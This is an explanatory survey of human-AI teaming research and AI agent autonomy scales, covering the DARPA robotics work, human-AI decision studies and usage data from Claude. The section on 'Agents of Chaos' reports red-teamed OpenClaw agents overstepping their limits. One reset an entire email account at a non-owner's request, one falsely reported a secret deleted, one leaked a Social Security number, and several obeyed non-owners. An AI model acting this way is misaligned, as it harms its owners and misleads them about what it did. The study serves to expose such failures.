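Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, studied what happens when a machine gets more autonomy but its human partner gets no help in coordinating with it. Each of 24 students at Delft University of Technology played a computer game with a software agent, in which the pair had to find coloured blocks in nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. The student and the agent each controlled a figure on the screen. They couldn't see each other, or any blocks outside the room they were in. The agent never made a mistake, so the students couldn't go wrong by trusting it too much. It reported when it had finished a task and nothing else.

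Each student played under four conditions:

1. The student commanded every step, such as entering a room or picking up a block.
2. One command covered several steps, but the student still made all the decisions.
3. The student told the agent which colour to find or deliver, and the agent chose which rooms to search.
4. The student gave a single command at the start, and the agent did the rest.

As the agent became more autonomous, the students gave fewer commands and found it less demanding to work with. They also found it harder to know what it was doing and would do next, as the lumberjack prediction suggests. Under the fourth condition, the agent blocked the student's way into a room far more often than under any other. The student and agent also spent time carrying blocks of the same colour when they needed only one. Fifteen students thought the third condition gave the best performance,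 and one liked it because it was "automatic, but still have control". Only four chose the fourth.

The experiment doesn't show that full autonomy made the pairs slower. Average completion times fell and then rose as autonomy increased, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues point out that 83% of the students had their fastest run under one of the three conditions without full autonomy. With four conditions, chance would produce 75%, or about two fewer students. Completion times varied by roughly 160 seconds from run to run, while duplicated work might add 30 seconds. If 160 seconds is the standard deviation, an experiment of this size could reliably detect only a difference of about two minutes between two conditions.

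The experiment also had no condition in which a fully autonomous agent told its partner which block it was fetching. That message alone might have prevented most of the duplicated work.

People share this kind of information without being asked. In *RT4T*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues describe a second experiment in which twelve people played the same game in teams of two to eight and could talk freely. About 60% of what they said was about where the blocks were or how the work was going, although they could have finished without saying any of it. When the blocks had to go in a more complicated order, progress updates became the main topic. Designers can use this as a guide to what a machine should report, but the experiment had no silent teams for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the talking helped.

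### The Virtual Robotics Challenge

Johnson's team at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) tried the remedy in June 2013, in the competition where its operator used a virtual hose to guide a simulated humanoid robot. The US military research agency DARPA ran the competition, which had three tasks. The robot had to walk across mud, hills and debris; connect a hose to a spigot and open a valve; and get into a vehicle, drive it along a road with obstacles and get out. Teams had five runs at each task, with thirty minutes and up to four points per run, so the maximum score was 60.

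DARPA delayed signals by at least half a second. It also limited how much data the teams could send, to encourage them to make their robots more autonomous. The IHMC team used Coactive Design and accepted the penalty for sending more data, so that the operator could take part in the work.

The team won with 52 points, against 39 for Worcester Polytechnic Institute and 34 for MIT. Johnson and colleagues say that 26 teams from eight countries qualified. IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)* (2017), the team's final report, gives the number of competing teams as 22, as does the software company TRACLabs, another competitor, so some teams may have qualified without competing. The winning robot fell 12 times, as often as the robot in second place. Its operators evidently were good at recovering from trouble as well as avoiding it.

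### Three versions of a script

The hose task is the most detailed example of how the team designed for joint work. The engineers first tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose. They recorded the commands from a successful attempt as a script and had the robot replay it. This failed repeatedly. The robot couldn't tell whether it had hold of the hose, and the operator had no chance to check because the script ran without stopping.

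In the second version, the script ran one step at a time, and the screen showed each movement before the robot made it. The operator could now see a bad grasp before it happened but could do little about it. If a step failed, the operator had to abandon the script and record a new one. This was still inadequate because the robot didn't always position its hand correctly.

The second version had added observability and predictability, and the third added directability. The operator could now change, repeat or skip a step. According to IHMC, each recorded command appeared on the screen as if the operator had just entered it. The script's positions were relative to the hose, so when the robot stood in a slightly different place, the operator could line up the virtual hose with the sensor data and reuse the script.

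The operators used 50 scripts in the five hose runs, and half ran without intervention. In an average run, the operators paused nine times to check the robot's work and made seven corrections. Eight scripts failed anyway, and the operators recovered from all eight by trying again, making adjustments or using another approach. The team scored 19 of the 20 points for the task, losing one in a run where the robot fell and ended up under the table.

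The ability to recover mattered more than one might expect when only eight of 50 scripts failed. A script succeeded 84% of the time, and a run used about ten scripts. If failures were independent and any one ended the run, only about 17% of runs would succeed (0.84¹⁰).

For 99% of arm commands, the operators dragged a virtual copy of the robot's arm on the screen. The virtual arm turned red if the real one couldn't reach that position. For the other 1%, they controlled the joints individually, and Johnson and colleagues report that without this option they would have failed three of the five runs. An engineer who simplified the interface by removing rarely used controls would probably have removed this one.

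### How much of the win was due to the design?

This is one team's account of its own win, and the team had other strengths. It worked on walking first because it already had good walking algorithms and simulation software, and it earned all 20 points for that task. It scored only 13 of 20 for driving. The engineers had run out of time to finish their autonomous driving software, so the operators steered with the arrow keys.

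The team also trained hard. The engineers built extra practice courses with steeper hills and stickier mud. Any team member could try out as an operator, but had to show that they could reliably score full marks, and do so again whenever the software changed. No operator was responsible for more than one task.

The team probably didn't win on walking alone. If it had scored 13 for walking, the second-placed team's average per task, it would still have won by 45 to 39. But good balance helps a robot reach for a hose as well as walk, and this calculation can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of practice.

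TRACLabs, which came fourth with 30 points, also kept its operator in the loop as much as possible. So if Coactive Design made the difference for the team that used it, it must have done so through the particular kinds of help it led that team to support.

The three versions of the script are a fairer comparison in one way, because the same engineers tried them on the same robot and task. But Johnson and colleagues give no failure rates for the first two, and the team had more experience when it built the third. They also concede that a creative designer could have thought of the same features without their method. The hose task is therefore good evidence that an operator should be able to correct a script, but weaker evidence that designers need an interdependence analysis table to discover this.

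### From simulation to a physical robot

DARPA later held two competitions with physical robots, the Trials in December 2013 and the Finals in June 2015. The IHMC team came second in both.

The team used the same method with the physical robot, but its operator needed to see more than the display for the simulated robot had shown. The simulated sensor data had been accurate, whereas the physical robot's joint-angle readings were slightly wrong and its laser scanner recorded false points behind the edges of objects such as valves. The engineers displayed the laser's readings of the robot's own body so that the operator could see how far an arm was from its reported position. They also coloured the joints that were near their limits, and added wide-angle cameras because the robot couldn't turn its head.

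Better displays didn't prevent lapses. At the Trials, the team knew that squatting to turn a valve strained the robot's weak knee, but the operators forgot to stand the robot up before walking it, and it collapsed. On the first day of the Finals, it fell while stepping down from cinder blocks because the operators hadn't realised that the step needed different settings. It fell again on the stairs, when they were short of time and the software had a bug. On the second day, they went slowly and completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. By then, the one robot had a main operator, a co-pilot with a checklist based on past mistakes, and two people planning strategy.

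*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects competitors' own accounts of the Finals. Each of the top six teams had made a major operator error that led to a fall, a failed task or a long delay. Atkeson and colleagues, who had also competed, concluded that the operators were the source of both the robots' good performance and many of the failures.

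They found that the leading teams used autonomy in much the same way. Operators pointed out objects, while software kept the robot balanced and planned its footsteps, which operators could usually adjust. The differences in results are therefore hard to attribute to how autonomous the robots were.

Atkeson and colleagues partly disagree with the lesson of the hose task. They report that operators wanted to control the robot in many ways and to switch between them quickly. But they also want interfaces to offer as few options as possible, and suggest that the best one may be a green "go" button and a much larger red "stop" button. Each extra option gives a hurried operator another chance to make a mistake, though removing options can leave the operator with no way to recover. One feature of their own robot avoided this tradeoff. When the software detected that the robot was pushing itself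 off balance, it froze the robot to give the operator time to intervene, which prevented several falls.

In *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) compared the teams' methods of interaction with their results. Teams that performed better tended to have a combination of features, including a balance between the operator's and the robot's contributions. This is only a correlation, and the teams also had different robots, but the finding doesn't depend on one team's opinion of its own design.

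### Do people and AI beat the better of the two?

AI advice is a simpler kind of joint work, in which the AI suggests an answer and a person decides. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 74 studies, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone compared such combinations with the person alone and the AI alone. The tasks included classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) report in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* that, on average, the combinations did worse than whichever was better alone.

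This is a demanding standard. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, an AI 80%, and the two together 76%. The AI has helped the person, but the person has overruled enough good advice that the pair does worse than the AI alone. The Swedish mammography trial can't show whether radiologists with AI support met this standard, because no group in the trial relied on the AI alone.

Combinations tended to do better than either people or AI alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Having a person review every answer from a more accurate AI may therefore make the results worse, unless the person can tell which answers are wrong. A designer may still want a person to decide, for example so that somebody is accountable, but shouldn't assume that this will improve accuracy.

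The meta-analysis covers only a narrow range of joint work. Berger and colleagues coded all 370 of its results by what the AI did. In 368, the AI offered one or more solutions and left the decision to the person (levels 2 to 4 on the 1978 scale). In the other two, the AI acted unless the person vetoed the action. People could ask for advice when they wanted it in only eight cases, and the AI chose when to offer it in only four. All the results came from artificial settings in which people had just one task. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't test Coactive Design, and it provides almost no evidence about AI agents that act.

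### Chances to learn

Berger and colleagues think the meta-analysis gives too gloomy a picture, because most of the studies gave people little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. In a typical study, people attended one session, had no practice and worked through about 30 cases without finding out the right answers. Only ten of the 74 studies included conditions with outcome feedback, which usually meant showing people the right answer after each case.

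They compared the results with and without feedback. The figures below give the difference between the combination and the better of the two alone, in standard deviations (Hedges' g), with 95% credible intervals in brackets. A positive number means the combination did better. The Bayes factor measures how strongly the data support the view that feedback makes a difference. A value of 1 means the data support neither view.

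| Results included | Without feedback | With feedback | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 2.4 |
| AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 21 |
| AI gave no explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | 0.6 |

The evidence that feedback helps is weak in general but much stronger when feedback is combined with explanations. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. This makes sense because an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people who never find out that the answer was wrong can't learn to distrust similar explanations. An explanation lets people see more of the basis for an answer, and feedback helps them predict when the AI will be wrong.

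However, the estimate for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 results, and its interval includes zero, so it doesn't establish that those combinations beat the better party. None of the studies varied whether people got feedback, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked, one at a time, the other features that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the pattern remained. The true benefit could be larger than it appears, because most studies reported only average performance, which combines people's first attempts with what they did after learning. In three studies with data on each case, people learned to follow a more accurate AI if they had useful information to learn from.

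Designers could act on this by recording how decisions turn out and telling the people who made them. That is easy when the result is immediate, for example when a robot drops a hose. In breast screening, radiologists can learn fairly soon whether a woman they recalled has cancer, but a cancer they missed may not be found until much later. Berger and colleagues warn that feedback helps less when it is late or unreliable. A clinic could instead have radiologists practise on old scans with known outcomes, including some that the AI got wrong.

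The two sets of evidence are also hard to compare because the people in them had different amounts of practice and feedback. The robot operators trained until they could reliably score full marks, and they saw at once when something failed. Most people in the AI studies had neither advantage. Some of the success that the IHMC team credits to its design may therefore be due to training, and trained users may get more from AI advice than the meta-analysis suggests. To separate the effects of design and training, researchers could give some people an AI whose answers they can only accept or reject, and others an AI they can also question and correct, then let half of each group practise with feedback.

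## Can an AI agent be given an autonomy level?

Most of the AI in those advice studies could only suggest an answer. An AI agent can also browse the web, run code, send email and spend money, so its developer has to decide how much of this it may do before a person gets involved. Since 2025, researchers have proposed many scales for this, and several of the later ones build on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025).

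### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues name five levels of autonomy after the role that remains for the user, meaning whoever made the request. (The user can be another AI agent.)

They illustrate the levels with a single request, in which the user asks how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level.

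| Level | User's role | How the research gets done | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests searches, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code. | The agent acts only when the user asks or approves |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent reads reports while the user analyses data. | Taking over the agent's work, and a shared view of progress |
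| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, and asks the user which topics to explore and whether its references are reliable. | Ways to give detailed feedback |
| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses its own sources and data. It asks for passwords, and for approval of the report format it has picked. | Approving important actions, and setting which ones need approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read a log of what it did. | An emergency off switch |

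Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because the agent asks questions at both. At Level 3 it might ask what the user wants from the report, while at Level 4 it proposes a casual document with bullet points and asks for a yes or no. A busy user will probably say yes and may never consider other options.

The agent's abilities are the same in every row, so the level must be the developer's choice. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow task. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which in practice depends largely on an agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

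However, each level covers both how often the agent asks for help and what the user can do without being asked. These decline together as the level rises, but they don't have to. Suppose the research agent never asks a question, but its user can open its notes at any time, correct them and take over. It would be at Level 5 based on its questions but at Level 2 based on the user's control. This could be a good design, since the user can still step in but isn't interrupted.

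Real products are also hard to place at one level. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the levels to 30 products, using public information and developers' comments rather than tests. Most products covered a range. ChatGPT Agent ran from Level 2 to Level 4. HubSpot's Breeze agents were at Levels 1 to 3 while a business was setting them up, and at Level 5 once they ran on automatic triggers. The one control that Level 5 requires is an off switch, but four products, including Breeze, acted autonomously and had no documented way to stop them. They may have had an undocumented one.

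### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, should certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The certifier would then run its own private tests. This would avoid a weakness of the SAE driving levels, which is that manufacturers assign them to their own products.

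Developers and auditors could use a certificate to decide what to examine. They might focus on long-term planning in a Level 4 or 5 agent, and on how a Level 2 or 3 agent asks for feedback. Certificates could also help developers combine agents from different companies. In a team of only Level 1 agents, every agent would wait for orders, while a team of only Level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or debug it. The certificate would be stored with the agent's other data, so other agents could read it.

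A certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. That is a problem for agents that can change themselves. OpenClaw, a popular open-source program, connects a language model to a person's files, accounts and messaging apps. Its agents can install software and rewrite their own instructions, so an agent could invalidate its certificate within hours.

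Users can change the level as well. OpenClaw is designed to have a person approve each action, which is Level 2 on a five-level scale from the think tank Interface. But *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many users choose "allow always", which in effect puts OpenClaw at Level 4. An accurate certificate would have to give the highest level that any setting allows.

Certifiers would also need a way to measure autonomy. Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation", in which testers first run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it is at Level 5. Otherwise, the testers add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it does. The agent's level depends on the type of help it needed.

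This procedure measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, but not whether it waits for help before acting. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of its tasks alone and 85% with advice. With a threshold of 80%, it is at Level 3, but lowering the threshold to 60% would move it to Level 5. If nothing makes the agent wait for advice, it can still act alone and fail 40% of the time, so a certificate for "Level 3 at most" would be false reassurance. A better test for a certificate might be to withhold the user's answer and see whether the agent stops.

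### Scales that rank something else

Other researchers rank the AI's role instead of the user's. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a scale by Morris and colleagues on which the AI is, from lowest to highest, a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert or an agent. The term "consultant" is easy to confuse because it refers to the AI at Level 2 on this scale but to the user at Level 3 on Feng's. Morris and colleagues also tie autonomy more closely to the AI's ability, since they expect higher levels to become available as AI improves.

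Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, adapts the driving levels to AI in general:

- Level 0: the machine follows a fixed program, like a factory arm that carries on even if the part is missing.
- Level 1: it supports what a person does, like a grammar checker.
- Level 2: it handles well-defined subtasks alone, like a robot vacuum cleaner.
- Level 3: it also decides when to hand control back, like a surgical robot that stitches a wound but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding.
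- Level 4: it works continuously within set limits, and a person can override it.
- Level 5: it works in all conditions without human oversight.

A third approach measures autonomy by the hardest task an agent can complete unaided. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) counts the steps in a task and measures how often agents succeed at tasks of each length. An agent's level is the largest number of steps at which its success rate still meets a chosen threshold. For example, if an agent completes 95% of four-step tasks, 84% of eight-step tasks and 60% of twelve-step tasks, its level is 8 at an 80% threshold and 4 at a 90% threshold.

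This helps users decide what to delegate. If a task is too long for the agent, they can split it into parts that are short enough. But it measures what Johnson and colleagues call self-sufficiency, and a developer could require approval for every step without changing the result.

The same coding agent can be rated very differently on these scales. Suppose a developer gives an agent a bug report. The agent plans the repair, edits the code and runs the tests without help, then waits for the developer to approve the change before it goes live. It reliably completes tasks of up to eight steps, but it doesn't recognise when a problem is beyond its ability.

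| Scale | What it ranks | The coding agent's level | What would raise the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | 4 | Removing the approval |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | 2, because it works only when called on, or 4, because it then leads the work | Giving the AI more of the lead |
| Mirsky | Independence from people, including knowing when to hand over | 2 | Recognising when to hand over |
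| Wang and colleagues | The longest task it reliably completes | 8 | Succeeding at longer tasks |

The same improvement can even raise an agent's level on one scale and lower it on another. If an agent that never involves its user learns to stop and ask for help when it can't handle a task, it can rise from Level 2 to Level 3 on Mirsky's scale, because recognising its limits is an ability. On Feng's scale, it falls from Level 5 to Level 4, because its user now has something to do. A company that told its staff to "keep autonomy low" would therefore discourage this improvement if it used Mirsky's scale and encourage it if it used Feng's.

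### Four powers and sixteen combinations

*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, September 2026) distinguishes four kinds of authority an agent can have: carrying out a task, breaking it into smaller ones, starting new tasks, and changing how the work is shared. It defines five autonomy levels according to which of these the agent has.

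| Level | Carry out tasks | Break them down | Start new ones | Change how work is shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: passive tool | No | No | No | No |
| 1: assistant that makes suggestions | No | No | No | No |
| 2: executes delegated tasks | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3: proactive actor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4: autonomous orchestrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The levels are nested, because an agent keeps all its powers as it moves up. Four yes-or-no powers can be combined in 2⁴ = 16 ways, but nested levels can cover at most five of them, by starting with no powers and adding one at a time. Levels 0 and 1 have the same powers and Level 3 adds two at once, so these levels cover only four combinations and leave the other twelve without a level.

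Some of the twelve would be strange, but the coding agent above is one of the twelve, and many coding tools work like it. It breaks tasks down and carries them out, but never starts one, because it waits for a bug report. It has more power than Level 2 allows and less than Level 3. Another example is a program that can start tasks but not carry them out. It monitors a website and opens a repair job when something breaks, but leaves the repair to engineers.

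The coding agent begins each part of the repair unprompted, which could count as starting tasks. Hasan and colleagues leave some room for this reading. They define starting a task as beginning it "without an external trigger", but their description of Level 3 mentions only subtasks within the assigned work. If subtasks count, the coding agent fits Level 3. But then it shares that level with an agent that searches the code every night and begins repairs nobody requested, and a manager would surely want to know which of the two she had.

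The simplest solution is to give the four answers and leave out the level. "Yes, yes, no, no" is nearly as short as "Level 3" and much clearer. The drawback is that some agents can no longer be ranked against each other. The coding agent is neither above nor below the program that opens repair jobs, just as a flight director is neither above nor below an autothrottle.

Hasan and colleagues also assign levels to an agent in a particular situation rather than to the agent itself. In their example, a team of AI agents writes and ranks software requirements. The developer and quality-assurance agents are at Level 1 while they only comment on another agent's draft. They move to Level 2 when each produces its own ranking, which counts towards the result. Hasan and colleagues have proposed the model but not yet tested whether it helps teams divide their work.

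### What Level 2 meant in "Agents of Chaos"

In early 2026, researchers gave a group of OpenClaw agents email accounts, a chat server, file storage and unrestricted use of the command line, in some cases with administrator rights. Twenty researchers spent two weeks using the agents and trying to make them misbehave. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven cases in which things went wrong.

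In one case, someone other than the owner wanted a secret protected, so the agent reset its entire email account. It reported that the secret was gone, although the data could still be recovered. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number but, when asked, forwarded the whole email thread containing it. Agents also turned brief requests into background processes with no end point.

Shapira and colleagues, who include Mirsky, placed the agents at Mirsky's Level 2. They reasoned that the agents could handle subtasks such as sending email and running commands, but did not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owners. This helps explain the background processes, since an agent that doesn't recognise the limits of its competence is unlikely to ask before starting something it can't manage.

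The label also fits how the agents worked from day to day, since people started most of the agents' actions. OpenClaw wakes an agent every thirty minutes to check whether anything needs doing, but the agents rarely used this to work towards a goal unprompted. This may be partly because the feature was unreliable at first, but even after the researchers fixed their setup, they didn't see agents use it this way without explicit instructions.

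But Mirsky's example of Level 2 is a robot vacuum cleaner. A manager who knew only the level might expect these agents to do as little damage as a vacuum cleaner, when they could delete files, send private messages and change their own instructions. She also wouldn't know that they often obeyed people who weren't their owners, which made several of the failures possible. Shapira and colleagues recognise part of the problem later in the paper, where they write that the agents take actions appropriate to Level 4 with a Level 2 understanding. The same agents therefore have two levels on one scale, and the gap between them is more informative than either level alone.

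The study was designed to find failures, so it shows that they can happen but not how often. The agents also resisted some attacks. Newer models may recognise their limits better, which would move them up to Level 3, but the level would still not describe what they can delete.

### The case for levels

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) make a practical case for levels in *Separating Capability from Permission*, based on their work at the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers of AI projects there include lawyers and risk specialists as well as engineers, and they may apply a framework inconsistently or ignore it if it is too complicated. A level fits on a form, and reviewers can use it to compare projects that have little else in common.

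Levels also work well in rules. A company can require a senior manager's approval for every agent above a certain level, much as regulators in other fields attach requirements to levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng's levels this way, with stricter controls for more autonomous agents. A rule based on a long task analysis would be more precise, but few people would follow it.

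Zheng and colleagues object that Feng's scheme has no procedure for assessing an agent's abilities or the consequences of giving it a particular level. They use two scales instead, one for what an agent can do and one for what it is allowed to do. One of their systems, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, is capable enough for Level 4, where it would pursue a goal without step-by-step supervision. The company allows it only Level 3, where people approve important actions, because a bad repair could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act at Level 3 but is limited to Level 2, where it only gives advice, because mistakes with equipment in a well are hard to undo.

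In this scheme, an agent's ability limits how much permission it can have. This prudent-sounding rule would exclude Feng's calculator, which can safely run all day despite having almost no ability. The two systems show that reviewers can use the scales, but not that the scales prevent accidents. Zheng and colleagues have also not yet studied how much reviewers' ratings of the same system vary.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adds a different second scale to Feng's levels. It rates what an agent can affect and whether anyone can undo the effects. An agent that reads new laws and posts summaries on an internal page and an agent that files contracts may both be at autonomy Level 5. On the second scale, the first is at Level 3 because it can only read outside sources, and the other is at Level 5 because its filings are hard to reverse. The paper argues that the less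 people check an agent's work, the more developers should limit what it can affect, for instance by letting it write drafts but not submit them. This approach would have helped with the agents in the chaos study, whose autonomy level did not show what they could destroy.

Some frameworks rate agents on more than one scale. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) scores seven dimensions of self-directed behaviour. Li and colleagues use six categories, including security and where the software runs, and find that all eight of the platforms they studied have different profiles. Different profiles are easy to get, however, because the categories allow 6,400 combinations. The extra categories do add information, since autonomy alone would have put three of the eight platforms at Level 3, but a reviewer has to be able to use that information. The Human Agency Scale rates tasks instead of agents.

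The claim that levels make agents easier to compare is currently the weakest argument for them, because each field is producing its own scale. *Data Agents* (2026) has six levels, modelled on the driving levels, for agents that work with data, and *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) has three for medicine. "Level 2" can mean that the agent only gives advice (Zheng and colleagues), that a person approves every action (Interface), that the agent and user share the work (Feng and colleagues) or that the agent does subtasks alone (Mirsky). A rule that mentions Level 2 therefore has to name the scale, and a buyer comparing two Level 2 agents should first check that both sellers used the same one.

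## How much control do people keep when they work with AI, task by task?

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) grades the tasks people use AI for instead of giving each product a level. Its Human Agency Scale has five grades of human involvement, from H1 (lowest) to H5 (highest). An accountant's job might include reformatting invoices at H1 and explaining an audit to an upset client at H5, so the job gets several grades instead of one.

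| Grade | Definition |
|---|---|
| H1 | The AI handles the task entirely alone |
| H2 | The AI needs minimal human input to perform at its best |
| H3 | The AI and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone |
| H4 | The AI needs human input to complete the task successfully |
| H5 | The AI can't function without continuous human involvement |

A higher grade means the person does more, which is the reverse of most autonomy scales. Shao and colleagues meant their scale as a counterweight to the SAE driving levels, which they describe as "AI-first". They don't consider higher grades better, because some tasks suit automation.

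### What workers said in 2025

Shao and colleagues took their tasks from a US Department of Labor database and kept those that people do on a computer at least once a month. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 workers in 104 occupations graded 844 tasks, each grading only tasks they had done themselves. Fifty-two AI researchers and engineers then graded the same tasks by what the technology could do at the time.

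Equal partnership (H3) was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, and the same grade as the experts on 26.9%. They chose less on the remaining quarter or so, so a wish to protect their jobs doesn't fully explain their choices.

Shao and colleagues call the workers' answers "desired" levels, but they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who would love to hand over her invoices but expects the AI to get them wrong should choose a high level. Some of the gap between workers and experts may therefore come from disagreement about how good AI is. Among workers who voiced concerns about using AI, the most common was distrust of its accuracy or reliability.

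The experts' grades are also uncertain. Their agreement scored 0.51, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, even after extra reviews of tasks they had disagreed about. Mathematicians and aerospace engineers were the only occupations they placed mostly at H5. AI has produced major mathematical results since then, so grades like these need regular updating.

The workers disagreed with each other too. Shao and colleagues analysed a related question, how much workers wanted AI to take over a task completely. After they adjusted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, only about 5% of the remaining variation in the answers came from differences between tasks. With only roughly eight ratings per task, about 30% of the variation in the tasks' average ratings would reflect real differences between tasks, and the rest would depend on who answered. If the human-agency grades vary in a similar way, the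 survey is more reliable for broad patterns than for any one task.

### What people did in 250,000 chats

*From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that studies of preferences mainly show what workers want AI to do, and that people may behave differently when they use a system. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the Human Agency Scale to 249,834 real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Anthropic randomly sampled the conversations from free and paying users of the Claude.ai website between 25 April and 9 May 2026.

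To protect users' privacy, the researchers never saw the conversations. They wrote labelling instructions, which Anthropic ran through Clio, a tool that uses an AI model to read and label each conversation. The researchers received only totals and descriptions for groups of similar conversations.

The model labelled 72% of the conversations as led by the person, with the AI assisting (H4). In another 18.2%, the AI worked alone or with minimal human input (H1 or H2), but this share varied widely between tasks.

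| Task | AI alone or nearly so |
|---|---|
| Making slide decks | 58.7% |
| Converting documents to another format | 53.3% |
| Making spreadsheets | 42.9% |
| Personal medical guidance | 4.9% |
| Fixing consumer hardware | 4.2% |

People may leave so much of this work to the AI because a bad slide is easy to spot and fix. Even so, the person was more involved in about 41% of the slide-deck conversations. Conversations about nearly every kind of task covered the whole scale, so Shao and colleagues conclude that the type of task doesn't determine how control is divided. In their view, users decide in each conversation how much control to keep.

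The spread is evidence against assigning one grade to "making slide decks", but weaker evidence that users choose how much control to keep. "Slide deck" covers both a five-minute school talk and a pitch to investors, so a finer list of tasks might account for some of the spread. Users may also get involved only because the AI's first attempt was poor. And the data are group totals, so they can't show whether the same person delegates more on some days than on others, or whether some people always delegate and others never do.

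### How engagement changes with the stakes

The model also rated the stakes of each conversation, based on how hard a mistake would be to undo, who would see the result and how much harm it could do. Private notes were in the lowest of four tiers and legal filings in the highest.

People generally put in more effort when more was at stake. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns in the lowest-stakes tier and 12.4 in the highest, and the share of people who used the AI's output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. Those true shares may be lower, since people can edit the text after leaving the chat. The share who substantially reworked the output rose from 46% in the lowest tier to 60% in the third.

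In the highest tier, however, this share fell back to 52%, while the share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues first suggest that people were checking the output carefully before relying on it, but later warn that human oversight may be weakening where it matters most. Each could be true of some users. Someone who asks what a contract clause means may be about to find a mistake, or may not know enough to recognise one. Many of the high-stakes conversations were about law and money, where asking for an explanation may be the most a non-specialist can do.

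### What the labels measure

The figure of 72% needs some care, because the model classified conversations using definitions that mix what a task needs with what the user did. The label for H4 was "human leads, AI assists", but its definition was that the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task". A conversation can fit that definition even if the user hardly led the work. For example, a user might ask for a tenancy letter, supply the address, dates and amount owed when the chatbot prompts for them, and send the letter without reading it. A chatbot also does nothing until someone writes to it, which may push conversations towards the higher grades.

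The researchers only lightly checked the labelling instructions against human judgement. For each kind of label, they compared the model's answers with their own on ten conversations from the public WildChat collection. The model agreed with them 56% of the time at first, and they revised the instructions until it agreed on all ten. Because they tuned the instructions on those same conversations, the final agreement doesn't show how accurate the labels are on new ones. Even if the model had labelled ten new conversations correctly, its error rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The researchers then tried the instructions on 10,000 more conversations, but only to see whether the labels varied enough to be useful.

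The sample also leaves out Claude Code, which writes and runs software, and Claude Cowork, a similar agent for other work. These agents may edit files before the user reads their output, whereas a chatbot's answer normally has no effect until the user reads it.

### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers some of this missing use. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but the user can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.)

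Anthropic thinks experienced users move from approving every step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect sign of monitoring. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so some of experienced users' extra interruptions may replace refusals. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. They don't interrupt in about 91% of turns, and the figures don't show whether they were watching during those turns.

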